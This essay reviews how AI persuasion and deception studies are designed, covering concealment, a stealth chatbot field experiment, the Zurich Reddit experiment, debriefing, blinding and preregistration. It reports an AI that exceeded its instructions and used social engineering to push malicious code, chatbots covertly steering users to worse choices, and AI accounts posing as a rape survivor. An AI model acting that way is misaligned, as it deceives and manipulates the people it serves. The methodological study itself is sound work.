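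Being open with participants about a study might even make an AI more persuasive. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* covers research by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues in which participants knew they were talking to an AI for a scientific study. The article suggests that this may have made the AI seem more neutral. A chatbot run by a political campaign would not have that advantage.

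Hiding an aim also achieves little if people would not have noticed it anyway. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 17.9% of people detected that an ordinary persuasive chatbot was promoting certain books, compared with 9.5% when the chatbot was instructed to conceal its intent. The chatbot did not sell more of the promoted books when it concealed its intent.

### How much real persuasion is hidden?

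Much AI persuasion and deception is hidden from the people it targets, and a test that warned its participants would be a poor guide to such cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. In one of the institute's own tests, a model went beyond its instructions and used social engineering (manipulating people to get around security) to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) warns that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising.

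But canvassers, charity fundraisers and campaign adverts usually make their aims clear. Hiding an AI canvasser's aim would make a test less realistic. It would also remove an obstacle that real campaigns face, because people may not want to talk to someone who is openly trying to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the US and the UK to evaluate political outreach. They report that people judged outreach less favourably when it aimed to persuade, and also when it was done by AI. They point out that most research on AI persuasion misses such reactions because it measures attitudes under "enforced exposure".

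Many targets of AI persuasion or deception know part of the truth. Someone who asks strangers online to challenge an opinion, for example, expects arguments but may not expect them from a machine. Realism therefore doesn't always justify hiding a test's purpose. In a realistic test, participants have to know what real targets would know, which may mean hiding the speaker's aim, its identity or nothing.

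### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion over a period much closer to the way people use chatbots. The preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

- The stealth group had a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever an economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the view that the participant already held.
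- The comparison group had an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group had an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers.

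The stealth effect is small even after allowing for chance. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make it smaller. Even with the 0.09 margin, the true stealth effect could be zero or as high as about 0.12, a third of the overt effect.

#### Why concealment can't explain the gap

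The two treatments differed in more than openness, so their results don't establish that AI persuades people only when they know about it.

| | Subject comes up in passing | Whole conversation about the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI argues covertly | 0.034 SD | Not tested |
| AI argues openly | Not tested | 0.36 SD |

Kalla's experiment cannot isolate the effect of concealment because no two of its groups differed only in whether the test's purpose was hidden from participants.

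Other studies fill a small part of these gaps. In most of them, telling people about an AI's aim either lowered persuasion or made no detectable difference. If openness had been the only difference between Kalla's groups, the overt conversation should have persuaded people no more than the stealth one, and perhaps less. It persuaded them more, so some other difference must have produced most of its lead.

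Covert persuasion can also have large effects when people give it their full attention. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, an AI secretly steered people who came to it for advice towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that this moved preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called the two manipulative advisers helpful. These figures show that hiding the aim doesn't by itself make persuasion weak, but they can't fill in Kalla's table, because choosing a fitness tracker is very different from changing a view on economic policy.

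The amount of persuasion is a more likely explanation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a typical conversation with a persuasive chatbot lasted seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words and the person wrote 68. Suppose Kalla's overt conversation was about that long, and that persuasion rises in proportion to the number of words. The stealth effect would then correspond to

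*614 × 0.034 ÷ 0.36 = 58 words*

of argument. That is a short paragraph in eight weeks. Persuasion probably doesn't rise so neatly with length, but the figure shows how little argument would be enough to explain the result if hidden and open arguments worked equally well.

An average across the whole stealth group also includes everyone whose conversations never touched on the policy. If *q* is the share of people who met the hidden arguments, and nobody else moved, the effect on those who met them is

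*0.034 ÷ q*

If one person in ten encountered the hidden arguments, the effect on that person would be 0.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the effect of the overt conversation. If everyone encountered them, the effect per person would be 0.034. The same average could therefore mean that hidden arguments hardly work, or that they work well but rarely come up. The difference might not matter to a campaign deciding whether to build such a chatbot, but it would matter to a safety researcher, because a chatbot whose hidden arguments work well could become much more effective by learning to raise the subject itself.

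People also read an argument differently when a chatbot slips it into an answer about something else. Someone who has asked for help with a household budget may skim a remark about the minimum wage, while someone in an overt conversation has only the argument to read.

Timing and demand characteristics could also have widened the gap. The overt conversation came at the end, when some of the hidden arguments could have been weeks old and their effects partly faded. It also made the study's purpose easier to guess, so some of the 0.36 may reflect politeness, which a chatbot can't elicit if nobody suspects it of trying to persuade them.

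### Do laboratory tests overstate the danger?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This conclusion depends on how rarely people would have such a conversation unless a survey experiment paid them to, not on whether concealment caused the gap.

Simon (2026) made a similar argument before Kalla's results appeared. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. It cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI is still cheaper, but by much less than the price of generating text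 would suggest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls persuasion in the laboratory "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That would be 170 to 340 long conversations per 100,000 voters texted. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 10 points, the average shift across all the voters contacted would have been 0.17 points.

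The reply rate is the strongest part of Tadepalli's case, and the rest is harder to interpret. Tadepalli notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads and then did worse than the polls had predicted, but too many other things affect an election for us to learn much about the ads from this, and the ads aren't conversational. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI texts to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that OpenAI caught and that attracted almost no audience, but operations that nobody caught may have done better.

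Laboratory results can also understate how persuasive AI is. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that practical and ethical limits stop researchers from testing models at their most persuasive. Real manipulators can lie, invent identities and persist for months. Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of AI persuasion in the world, and ranks current systems between an average person and an average professional persuader.

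The laboratory effects also extend beyond slider ratings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found sizable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions, and an AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. These results answer doubts about whether people are sincere when they report being persuaded. But participants still had to be in the conversation, so the results don't show how many people an AI would reach outside an experiment.

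Both sides could be right if they are measuring different things. A survey experiment estimates the effect of a conversation on someone who has it. Kalla's experiment estimates the effect of a chatbot that argues about one policy and waits for users to bring it up. Treating the first estimate as a forecast for a whole electorate will overstate the danger, and treating the second as a limit on what AI can do will understate it. An assistant that chose when to raise a subject, or that people asked how to vote, would have more opportunities to persuade.

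A shift of 1 percentage point could also matter occasionally. If everyone used a chatbot that persuaded 1% of the half of the electorate that opposed a policy, overall support would rise by half a point, enough to decide a very close referendum. But that would require a single persuader to control everyone's chatbot, and the true effect may be zero.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

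Paid participants give an AI their attention because it is part of the job. A team at the University of Zurich instead used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a symbol called a *delta* to replies that change their view.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. Neither the forum's users nor its moderators had agreed to this. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, in their words, "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published". But according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, some comments claimed to come from a rape survivor, someone who worked with trauma patients, or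 a Black person opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, cites experts' warnings that malicious actors could use generative AI to deceive the public on an unprecedented scale. According to Improve the News' *Reddit Threatens Legal Action Over Secret AI Bot Experiment*, the researchers justified the secrecy by arguing that studies based on consent can't show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them, and that earlier research had used artificial settings and paid participants.

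The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Linch reports that this placed the AI at the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

The researchers then told the moderators what they had done, as "part of a disclosure step" in the study. Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that the moderators announced the "unauthorized experiment" to the forum's 3.8 million users in April 2025, and that Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical". The university initially stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action.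 The university later told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published.

Reddit let the moderators release a public archive of the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* uses it to study how the AI took on identities and signalled authority.

#### Did secrecy make the result more valid?

It did in one respect. Nobody paid the posters to read the AI's replies, which had to compete with other people's, and survey experiments can't easily reproduce those conditions.

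But the experiment didn't show how people react when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them, because posters on r/changemyview have asked strangers to change their minds. The researchers hid only the use of AI and the existence of the study. People who invite counterarguments are also probably easier to persuade than people who never would, so the experiment had its own opt-in bias.

Deltas are a limited measure too. A poster awards one in public, perhaps partly out of courtesy, and it doesn't measure how far the poster's view moved or whether the change lasted. The AI also used invented identities. An account of an assault by a supposed survivor may persuade people because they take it as testimony, so the number of deltas doesn't measure how well the AI argues without lying.

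Linch contrasts the Reddit AI's 98th percentile result with a test in which OpenAI had GPT-4o write arguments like those on the forum, and contractors' ratings placed it at about the 78th. The gap doesn't show how much secrecy adds, because any of several other differences between the tests could account for it. The contractors only rated arguments, while the Reddit posters were the people the AI was trying to persuade, and ratings are a poor guide to which messages change minds. The AI on Reddit could also invent a life story.

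The researchers could have asked the forum's moderators for permission. The moderators said they had already helped more than a dozen research teams, and they considered an OpenAI experiment on an offline archive of the forum acceptable, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. An experiment on an archive can't show whether a live poster would have changed their mind. Telling users that some accounts might belong to an AI study would have allowed a live test and given people a choice about taking part, but it would also have made them more suspicious of every reply.

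### What deception costs

Participants who discover a deception are more suspicious in later studies. Collins (2025), in *The AI that wasn't*, explains that this is one reason experimental economists have a strong norm against lying to participants. Some economics journals reject papers without review if the experimenters lied. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have no such norm.

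Suspicion can distort the results of the study that causes it and of later studies. Collins gives the example of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors gave obviously wrong answers to see whether participants would go along with them. Participants who suspected the deception reacted differently from those who didn't. Collins doesn't estimate the harm to other people's research, which is harder to measure. That harm is likely to be a particular problem for tests of AI deception, because many research teams recruit from the same few websites and suspicious judges call more statements lies whatever the AI does.

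The economists' norm mainly concerns false statements rather than omissions. Collins accepts that experiments must leave some things out, because researchers can't describe every condition to every participant. Lin and colleagues did both in their AI study. They gave voters a true but incomplete description of the study, and they also told them that the AI was neutral, although it had instructions to support a candidate.

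That kind of false reassurance may not be necessary. Participants in the original version of Costello's conspiracy experiments also heard that the AI was neutral, and in *Just the Facts* the effect persisted when the researchers told participants what the AI was trying to do.

#### Experiments with no AI in them

Collins is especially concerned about studies that claim to use an AI but don't. In one, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to make meals low in carbohydrates with advice from a "simulated AI". The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it right 75% of the time. This gave them exact control over the errors, but the results apply to real AI only if participants believed the advice came from one. Collins suspects that many participants in experiments over the past decade didn't believe they were dealing with a real AI.

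Researchers also misdescribe real systems. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that a model was 85% accurate, when its true accuracy was 70.8% on one set of cases and 66.5% on another. They chose the practice cases so that the model got 85% of them right, which kept participants from finding out. They defended the false figure as realistic because a model often does worse on new data than on its training data.

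Even without this selection, people could hardly have noticed. Collins points out that someone who sees a model get 12 of 15 practice cases right can't tell whether its accuracy is 70% or 85%. Collins gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 90%, but a standard calculation gives a wider one, roughly 55% to 93%, which strengthens the point.

Researchers have much less need to fake an AI now that they can use a real chatbot, but a real one gives them less control. It might make its mistakes in the wrong places or refuse its instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told several models to promote conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused.

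#### Can a debriefing undo the harm?

That study also offers some of the best evidence on debriefing. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, but later corrections reversed the increase. This is reassuring for researchers who have to expose people to falsehoods, at least when they explain specifically what was false.

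People whose AI had promoted a conspiracy theory also trusted AI more afterwards than people whose AI had argued against one. A debriefing that corrects only their belief in the theory might leave that trust in place.

A thorough debriefing repairs the harm of one study, but it also tells people that researchers deceived them, which creates the suspicion that economists worry about. A debriefing works only if it reaches everyone. A survey can require participants to read one before they get paid, but someone on Reddit who read a fabricated account of an assault and then left the forum might never have learned that an AI wrote it.

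### What researchers can do short of concealment

| Approach | What people know beforehand | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The AI's aim and position | Overstates resistance if real targets would be unaware |
| Broad but true description | The general subject, such as how people use chatbots | People may guess the rest, or resent not having known it |
| Advance consent to deception | Some of what they read may be false | May make people suspicious |
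| Cover story | A false account of the purpose | Damages trust once people learn the truth |
| No consent | Nothing | People can't refuse or withdraw, and may miss the debriefing |

A broad but true description of the test is probably the best default. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's control group gave informed consent but learned only at the end that the chatbot had instructions to persuade. The chatbot still moved that group by more than 12 points, so obtaining consent didn't prevent a large effect.

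When the AI has to lie, researchers can ask participants to consent in advance. In their test of unreliable advisers, Jones and colleagues authorised the AI to lie and told it that the participant "has signed a waiver acknowledging that they may be deceived" and would learn the right answers afterwards. Participants often followed the adviser even after it had repeatedly been wrong, so advance consent doesn't necessarily make people wary. But every participant had consented, so the experiment can't show how much more they would have trusted the adviser without the waiver.

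The effect of such a warning may depend on how soon the deception follows. Someone who reads that an AI may lie and talks to it a minute later still has the warning in mind. In an eight-week study, participants could agree at the start that their chatbot might sometimes argue for a position, without being told when or on what topic, and might well stop thinking about it within days. Researchers could test this by starting the hidden persuasion immediately for some participants and a month later for others.

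Researchers can also reduce the harm without changing what participants know. In the election experiments, they randomised which candidate the AI supported so that the study would not shift opinion overall, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). This protects the election more than it protects individual voters, who may still leave with changed minds, so the debriefing matters more for them.

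## Blinding, framing checks and preregistration

Hiding a study's purpose from participants is one form of *blinding*, or keeping people unaware of the hypothesis or of which group a participant is in. Researchers can also blind the people who run a study, score its transcripts or analyse its data, usually without deceiving anyone. Some framing effects remain even when everyone is blinded, so researchers also need ways to measure them. In *preregistration*, researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, measures and analyses before anyone sees the data, which limits the choices they can make once they know the results.

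### Who can be blind, and to what?

It is easy to blind participants to what other groups experience. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 Americans classified blurred images with advice from an AI, and half of them expected a researcher to review how often they had followed it. Each person saw only one version of the instructions, because seeing both would have revealed the experiment's purpose.

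It is much harder to blind participants to their own treatment. Someone who has heard nine minutes of arguments for net zero knows what the conversation was about. Hiding the speaker's identity often fails too. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment, nearly everyone without a label still recognised the AI. Blinding also has ethical limits. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), which describes software for adding chatbots to surveys, advises researchers to state on the consent form that participants will talk to an LLM. Researchers who withhold this need explicit approval from an ethics committee.

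Human persuaders have to know which position to argue for, but they don't need to know the hypothesis, what participants read beforehand or that an AI is doing the same job. This blinding fails if a participant mentions their instructions. When staff can't be blinded, researchers can collect the results before staff meet the participants. Almog hosted every video call and knew each participant's group, but participants had already completed the image task and the final questions, so Almog's manner couldn't have affected their answers. The experiment tested whether expecting a call would affect them.

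A chatbot is easier to blind than a person because it receives only what researchers send it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr blinded theirs by keeping group assignments from its server, and then checked the transcripts. Neither the opening messages nor the average message differed significantly in length between groups. The chatbot sent more messages to people who had read about its intent, but only because those people chose to chat for longer.

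Participants can still break this blind by telling the chatbot what they have read. Someone who accuses it of following orders will get a different reply from someone who asks about the policy. In one conversation in the intent group, the chatbot revealed its assigned strategy. It also declined to persuade in five of the 1,500 conversations, three of them in the intent group. These cases are too rare to explain the result. If a warning changes what people write, and the chatbot replies differently as a result, that difference is part of the warning's effect. Researchers who want to hold the AI's words constant have to use fixed messages instead of a conversation.

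A coder on the research team knows the hypothesis even when blind to which condition a text came from. *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a study of sycophancy in AI models, reports blinding its two coders, but they were the lead author and a research assistant who worked with the lead author. Outside coders would be safer. Researchers can also ask coders to guess the condition of each text. If the guesses are clearly better than chance, the coders could identify the condition from the texts, and their expectations could have affected their scores.

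Analysts can work with groups labeled A and B, but in a persuasion test they can soon work out which is which, because the group whose opinions barely moved is probably the control. It is better to shuffle the assignments at random, write all the analysis code on the shuffled data, and restore the real assignments only when the code is finished. That way, analysts can't tell while writing the code which choices would make the AI look more persuasive.

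### What did participants guess?

The simplest framing check is to ask participants what they thought the study was about. *The Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis Scale* (Rubin, 2016) describes a four-item questionnaire for this purpose. One item is "I knew what the researchers were investigating in this research", which participants rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In published studies that used the questionnaire, participants' answers were consistent across items, and participants tended not to be very aware of the hypothesis. Participants in AI persuasion tests may be more aware, because the repeated questions reveal so much about it.

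The questionnaire measures how sure people feel that they know the study's purpose, not whether they are right. Someone convinced that a persuasion study is about typing speed would get a high score. An open question shows what people guessed, but someone then has to score the answers, preferably without knowing which group each person was in.

A list of possible hypotheses is easier to score, but some people will pick the right one by luck. In Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, 33% of uninformed participants picked the right hypothesis from six or seven options. If the people who had no idea chose at random from six, the share who really knew was

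*(0.33 − 1/6) ÷ (1 − 1/6) = 0.20*

or about one in five.

#### Why not drop the people who guessed?

Excluding participants who guessed the hypothesis can bias the results, because researchers usually ask for the guess at the end, when the treatment may have influenced it. People who notice their own opinion changing may conclude that the study was about persuasion, and so may people who notice the AI's tactics and resist them.

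Suppose an AI moves 50 of 100 treated people by 16 points and doesn't move the other 50. The average effect is 8 points, and all of it is real because nobody is trying to please the researchers. Forty of the treated people guess the hypothesis, and the researchers drop them.

| Who guessed | Treated people left | Average shift among them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 who moved, 10 who did not | 20 who moved, 40 who did not | 5.3 points |
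| 10 who moved, 30 who did not | 40 who moved, 20 who did not | 10.7 points |

If nobody in the control group moved, the study would report an effect of 5.3 or 10.7 points instead of 8. Keeping everyone and adjusting statistically for the guess reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If 10 of 100 control participants also guessed, a standard regression would give about 6.5 points in the first case and 9.5 in the second.

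The same problem arises whenever researchers exclude people because of something they did after random assignment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran participants' writing through an AI-text detector, which flagged 92 people (6.1%), mostly for their chat messages. It flagged 0.7% of people who had written fewer than 50 words and 18.7% of those who had written more than 200, so excluding the flagged people would have removed many who wrote a lot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr sensibly kept them in the main analysis and reported a second analysis without them. Excluding them changed the intent disclosure's effect, compared with the AI label alone, only from 6.83 points to 7.25.

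Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring awareness before the treatment, or by asking people who never receive it. Orne suggested showing people an experiment's procedure without putting them through it, then asking what they thought the experimenter expected. For an AI persuasion test, researchers could show 100 people the advert, the consent form and the questions. If most predict that opinions will move towards the AI's position, the framing reveals the hypothesis. However, their answers can't show whether participants would act on that knowledge.

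### Follow-ups that look like separate studies

People who changed their answers to please a research team have less reason to do so in a survey that seems to come from someone else. In a *disguised follow-up*, researchers contact participants again under a different study title and mix the questions of interest with unrelated ones. They also need to change the wording or the type of scale so people don't recognise the questions and repeat their earlier answers.

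The AI's effect may be smaller in the follow-up survey because participants were being polite earlier or because they have since forgotten some of what the AI told them. To separate these explanations, researchers can randomly assign half the participants to a follow-up that is openly linked to the first study and the other half to one that hides the link, sending both after the same delay. If the AI's effect is 4 points in the linked survey and 3 in the disguised one, about 1 point depends on people knowing that the same researchers are asking.

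The disguise fails if people recognise the topic, which is likely when few other studies on the website ask about it. It also means deceiving participants again and putting off the full debriefing. Researchers can't always wait to debrief people. In the election experiments, Rand and colleagues debriefed American participants before election day because they didn't want to affect the vote.

### Randomising the frame itself

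Researchers can measure how much the frame changed the result by randomly assigning the frame as well as the persuasion. Asking people what they guessed doesn't show this. In the simplest version, half the participants read that the study is about public policy, and half read that it tests whether AI can change people's minds. Within each half, some people have a persuasive conversation and others discuss something unrelated.

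| Made-up average final answers | Persuasive conversation | Unrelated conversation | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study "about public policy" | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Study "about AI changing minds" | 67 | 52 | 15 |

With *E(f)* again standing for the AI's effect under frame *f*, the frame's influence on the result is

*E(changing minds) − E(public policy) = (67 − 52) − (60 − 51) = 6 points*

The wording has to be true for all four groups. Experimenters can tell everyone that "an AI may try to change some participants' minds", but not that "this AI will try to change your mind", because that would be false for people who then discuss dogs. If experimenters use the frames to ask openly for higher or lower answers, the design becomes the bounding method of de Quidt and colleagues.

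#### How many people does this take?

The frame difference combines four averages, each with its own random error, so it is much harder to detect than the AI's effect. Suppose *N* people divide equally among the four groups, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers that remains after adjusting for people's first answers. Each average then has a variance of *σ*² ÷ (*N*/4), or 4*σ*²/*N*, and the variance of the frame difference is the sum of the four, 16*σ*²/*N*. To detect a true difference of *Δ* points, researchers need

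*N = 16σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ Δ²*

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a residual standard deviation of 20 points, a difference of 6 points requires

*16 × 20² × 2.8² ÷ 6² ≈ 1,400 people*

and a difference of 3 points requires about 5,600. Halving the difference always quadruples the sample. By comparison, about 140 people in two groups would be enough to detect an AI effect of 9.4 points, the average in the *Science* experiments. A study can therefore be large enough to show that an AI persuades people and still be far too small to show whether the frame matters.

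A residual standard deviation of 20 points is realistic, since it was 19.4 in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Before any adjustment, participants' final answers had a standard deviation of about 27, so detecting a 6-point frame difference without the first answers would take about 2,500 people. Repeating the questions makes the hypothesis easier to guess, but it also means far fewer people are needed to measure framing effects.

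With 1,400 people, the frame difference has a margin of error of about 4.2 points either way, so a result near zero would still be compatible with a difference of 3 or 4 points. To show that the frame makes little difference, researchers need an equivalence test like the one for the AI label. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of ruling out differences of 3 points or more takes

*16 × 20² × (1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ 3² ≈ 6,100 people*

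A 6-point difference also wouldn't show whether the frame made people more open to the AI's arguments or just more willing to report a change. A disguised follow-up would help separate the two.

### What preregistration can prevent

Researchers who analyse data without a plan can choose the outcome, exclusions and statistical model that give the most striking result, perhaps without realising it. Preregistration lets readers compare the reported analysis with the original plan. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr preregistered their hypotheses, screening rules, statistical models and the limits for their equivalence tests, and labelled some later analyses as exploratory.

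It is especially important to set the limits of an equivalence test in advance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr based their limit of 3.7 points on the spread of answers in a pilot, but the final data would have supported a limit as tight as 2.1. Without a preregistered limit, researchers could choose 2.1 after seeing the data to make the evidence look stronger, or choose a looser limit if the result were less clear.

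#### When reviewers see the plan too late

A *registered report* goes further than preregistration. A journal sends the plan to reviewers before the researchers collect data, so the researchers can still make changes the reviewers suggest. If the plan is good enough, the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are.

In their published review of Lin and colleagues' election experiments, Nai and Vargiu pointed out that an answer of 50 on the scale from Harris to Trump could mean that someone liked both candidates equally, disliked both or didn't care. They also wondered whether making people weigh the candidates against each other had exaggerated the effect. It was too late to change the question by then, and they called this "an excellent argument in favor of registered reports". They listed the issue as minor and didn't ask for changes.

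Rand and the other researchers replied that a direct contrast gave the cleanest measure of the effect. They had also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, with options for third candidates and not voting, and the AI changed those answers to a similar degree. This is a good reply to the worry about exaggeration, but it's still unclear what people meant by an answer of 50.

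### The dispute over 40 uncorrected models

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real effect. With 40 independent tests and no real effects, researchers should expect two false positives, and the chance of at least one is

*1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%*

Corrections for multiple comparisons make it harder for each result to count as significant. The *Bonferroni* correction divides the usual .05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 40 tests each result needs a *p*-value of .00125 or less. The *Holm* correction starts with the same threshold but loosens it slightly after each result that passes, from .05/40 to .05/39 and so on. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used Holm within groups of related hypotheses. Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of even one false positive. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false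 positives among significant results.

An anonymous reviewer asked Lin and colleagues to correct for multiple comparisons. The researchers said this confused them, because they had preregistered only two outcomes for the presidential experiment and one main outcome for each of the others, with an obvious prediction that the AI would move people towards its side. They added that the results had since replicated in Canada and Poland, and that corrections change *p*-values but not effect sizes.

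The reviewer still objected that the article, whose supplement contained more than 40 outcome models, treated dozens of outcomes, subgroups and interactions as confirmed findings. One example was an interaction involving whether the AI discussed the candidates' policies or their characters (*p* = .038), which the reviewer said wouldn't survive a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

In reply, the researchers added *q*-values, which are *p*-values adjusted for the expected share of false positives. They used a refinement of Benjamini–Hochberg that estimates how many tests involve no real effect and corrects less when that number is small. They also added the label "post hoc" to the analyses they hadn't preregistered. The interaction remained significant after the correction. A difference between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalising psychedelics did not, so they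 removed a sentence speculating about it. The reviewer had no further concerns.

The two sides could reach different conclusions about the same *p*-value if they group the tests differently. In a group of 40, the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg method would count a *p*-value of .038 as significant only if at least 31 of the tests had *p*-values of .05 or less. In a group of four, it would count .038 as significant even if the other three *p*-values were also .038. A preregistration should therefore list the tests in each group as well as the hypotheses.

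The researchers were right that their main result, which they had preregistered and replicated, didn't depend on this. The reviewer was also right to ask for a clearer line between planned tests and later exploration. Picking out the significant results from many noisy subgroups tends to select estimates that are too large, and correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't shrink them.

### Preregistering a leading instruction does not make it neutral

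A preregistration shows when researchers chose their wording, but not whether it was fair. The instruction "Please keep an open mind, as this AI has helped many people see the facts" encourages people to agree even if it is preregistered. Lin and colleagues preregistered their main analyses but still falsely assured participants that the AI was neutral. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't remove bias caused by wording either.

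Even a change made for practical reasons can alter the frame. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested their chatbot, it refused to argue for a flat tax in five of ten attempts. The proposal was for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". They changed this to say that some lower-income people *may* pay more, and the chatbot then agreed every time. Participants rated the policy in this milder wording too, which probably made it sound more attractive. Everyone assigned this policy saw the same wording, so the change didn't favour any group, but the results for this policy can't be compared directly with those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

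### Do reporting standards cover the frame?

Readers can judge a frame only if researchers publish it. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026, introduced a 14-item checklist called GUIDE-LLM. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues developed it in two rounds, with panels of 68 and then 80 experts, and kept only the items that more than two-thirds of the second panel wanted to include.

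The checklist has an item for reporting the exact prompts researchers gave the AI, because small changes in wording can alter its output. It has no equivalent item for participant instructions or recruitment text. The full version, *GUIDE-LLM*, does include an item on the instructions given to people who had to make subjective judgments about the AI's output, but this covers raters and coders better than targets. Conversation transcripts and a discussion of ethics that mentions deception and debriefing are both optional. A team could therefore complete all 14 items without revealing that it had told participants the AI was neutral.

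Two other standards cover instructions better. A conference checklist reproduced in *Failing to Falsify* (2026) covers whether a paper includes the full text of participants' instructions, screenshots where applicable, and details of payment, but it doesn't mention the recruitment advert. The Association for Computational Linguistics checklist has separate items for instructions and recruitment, according to *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), but the recruitment item calls for a description rather than the advert itself. None of these three standards explicitly requires researchers to publish the recruitment text.

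The wording of a recruitment advert can affect who takes part. Almog's advert told people that they would have to join a video call with their camera and microphone on. Almog suspects that this put off the people who would mind being watched the most, so the effect may be larger in the general population. Readers can consider that possibility only because Almog reported the requirement.

Researchers also don't always follow existing standards. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed computational linguistics papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people evaluated medium-length and long texts, and found that many left out important details. It proposes a minimum set of 20 items for future papers to report, and argues that researchers can describe details such as recruitment and task guidelines briefly.

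Researchers sometimes have good reasons to withhold material. Rand and the other researchers published their data, analysis code and prompts, but not the conversations or the chatbot's code, because someone could use them to build a more persuasive AI. That reason doesn't apply to adverts, consent forms or survey questions, so researchers can normally publish everything participants read before and after the conversation.

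### A protocol for future tests

The steps below are in the order that a research team would carry them out.

| Step | Bias it addresses | What stays uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft everything participants will read, and ask outsiders what they think the researchers expect | Demand characteristics | Guesses that people form during the conversation |
| 2. Preregister the main outcome, exclusions, groups of tests and smallest effect that matters, if possible as a registered report | Selective analysis | Leading wording and poor questions that reviewers miss |
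| 3. Randomly vary whether the advert mentions AI, and finish screening before assigning groups | Opt-in bias | People who refuse every version |
| 4. Randomly assign both the frame and the persuasive or unrelated conversation | Frames that affect one group more than the other | Frames that nobody tested |
| 5. Tell every group the same things about the speaker, unless the study is testing that information | Different beliefs about the speaker | What people infer from its messages |
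| 6. In deception tests, include honest speakers and tell every judge the same thing about how common lies are | Mistaking suspicion for skill | How many lies judges privately expect |
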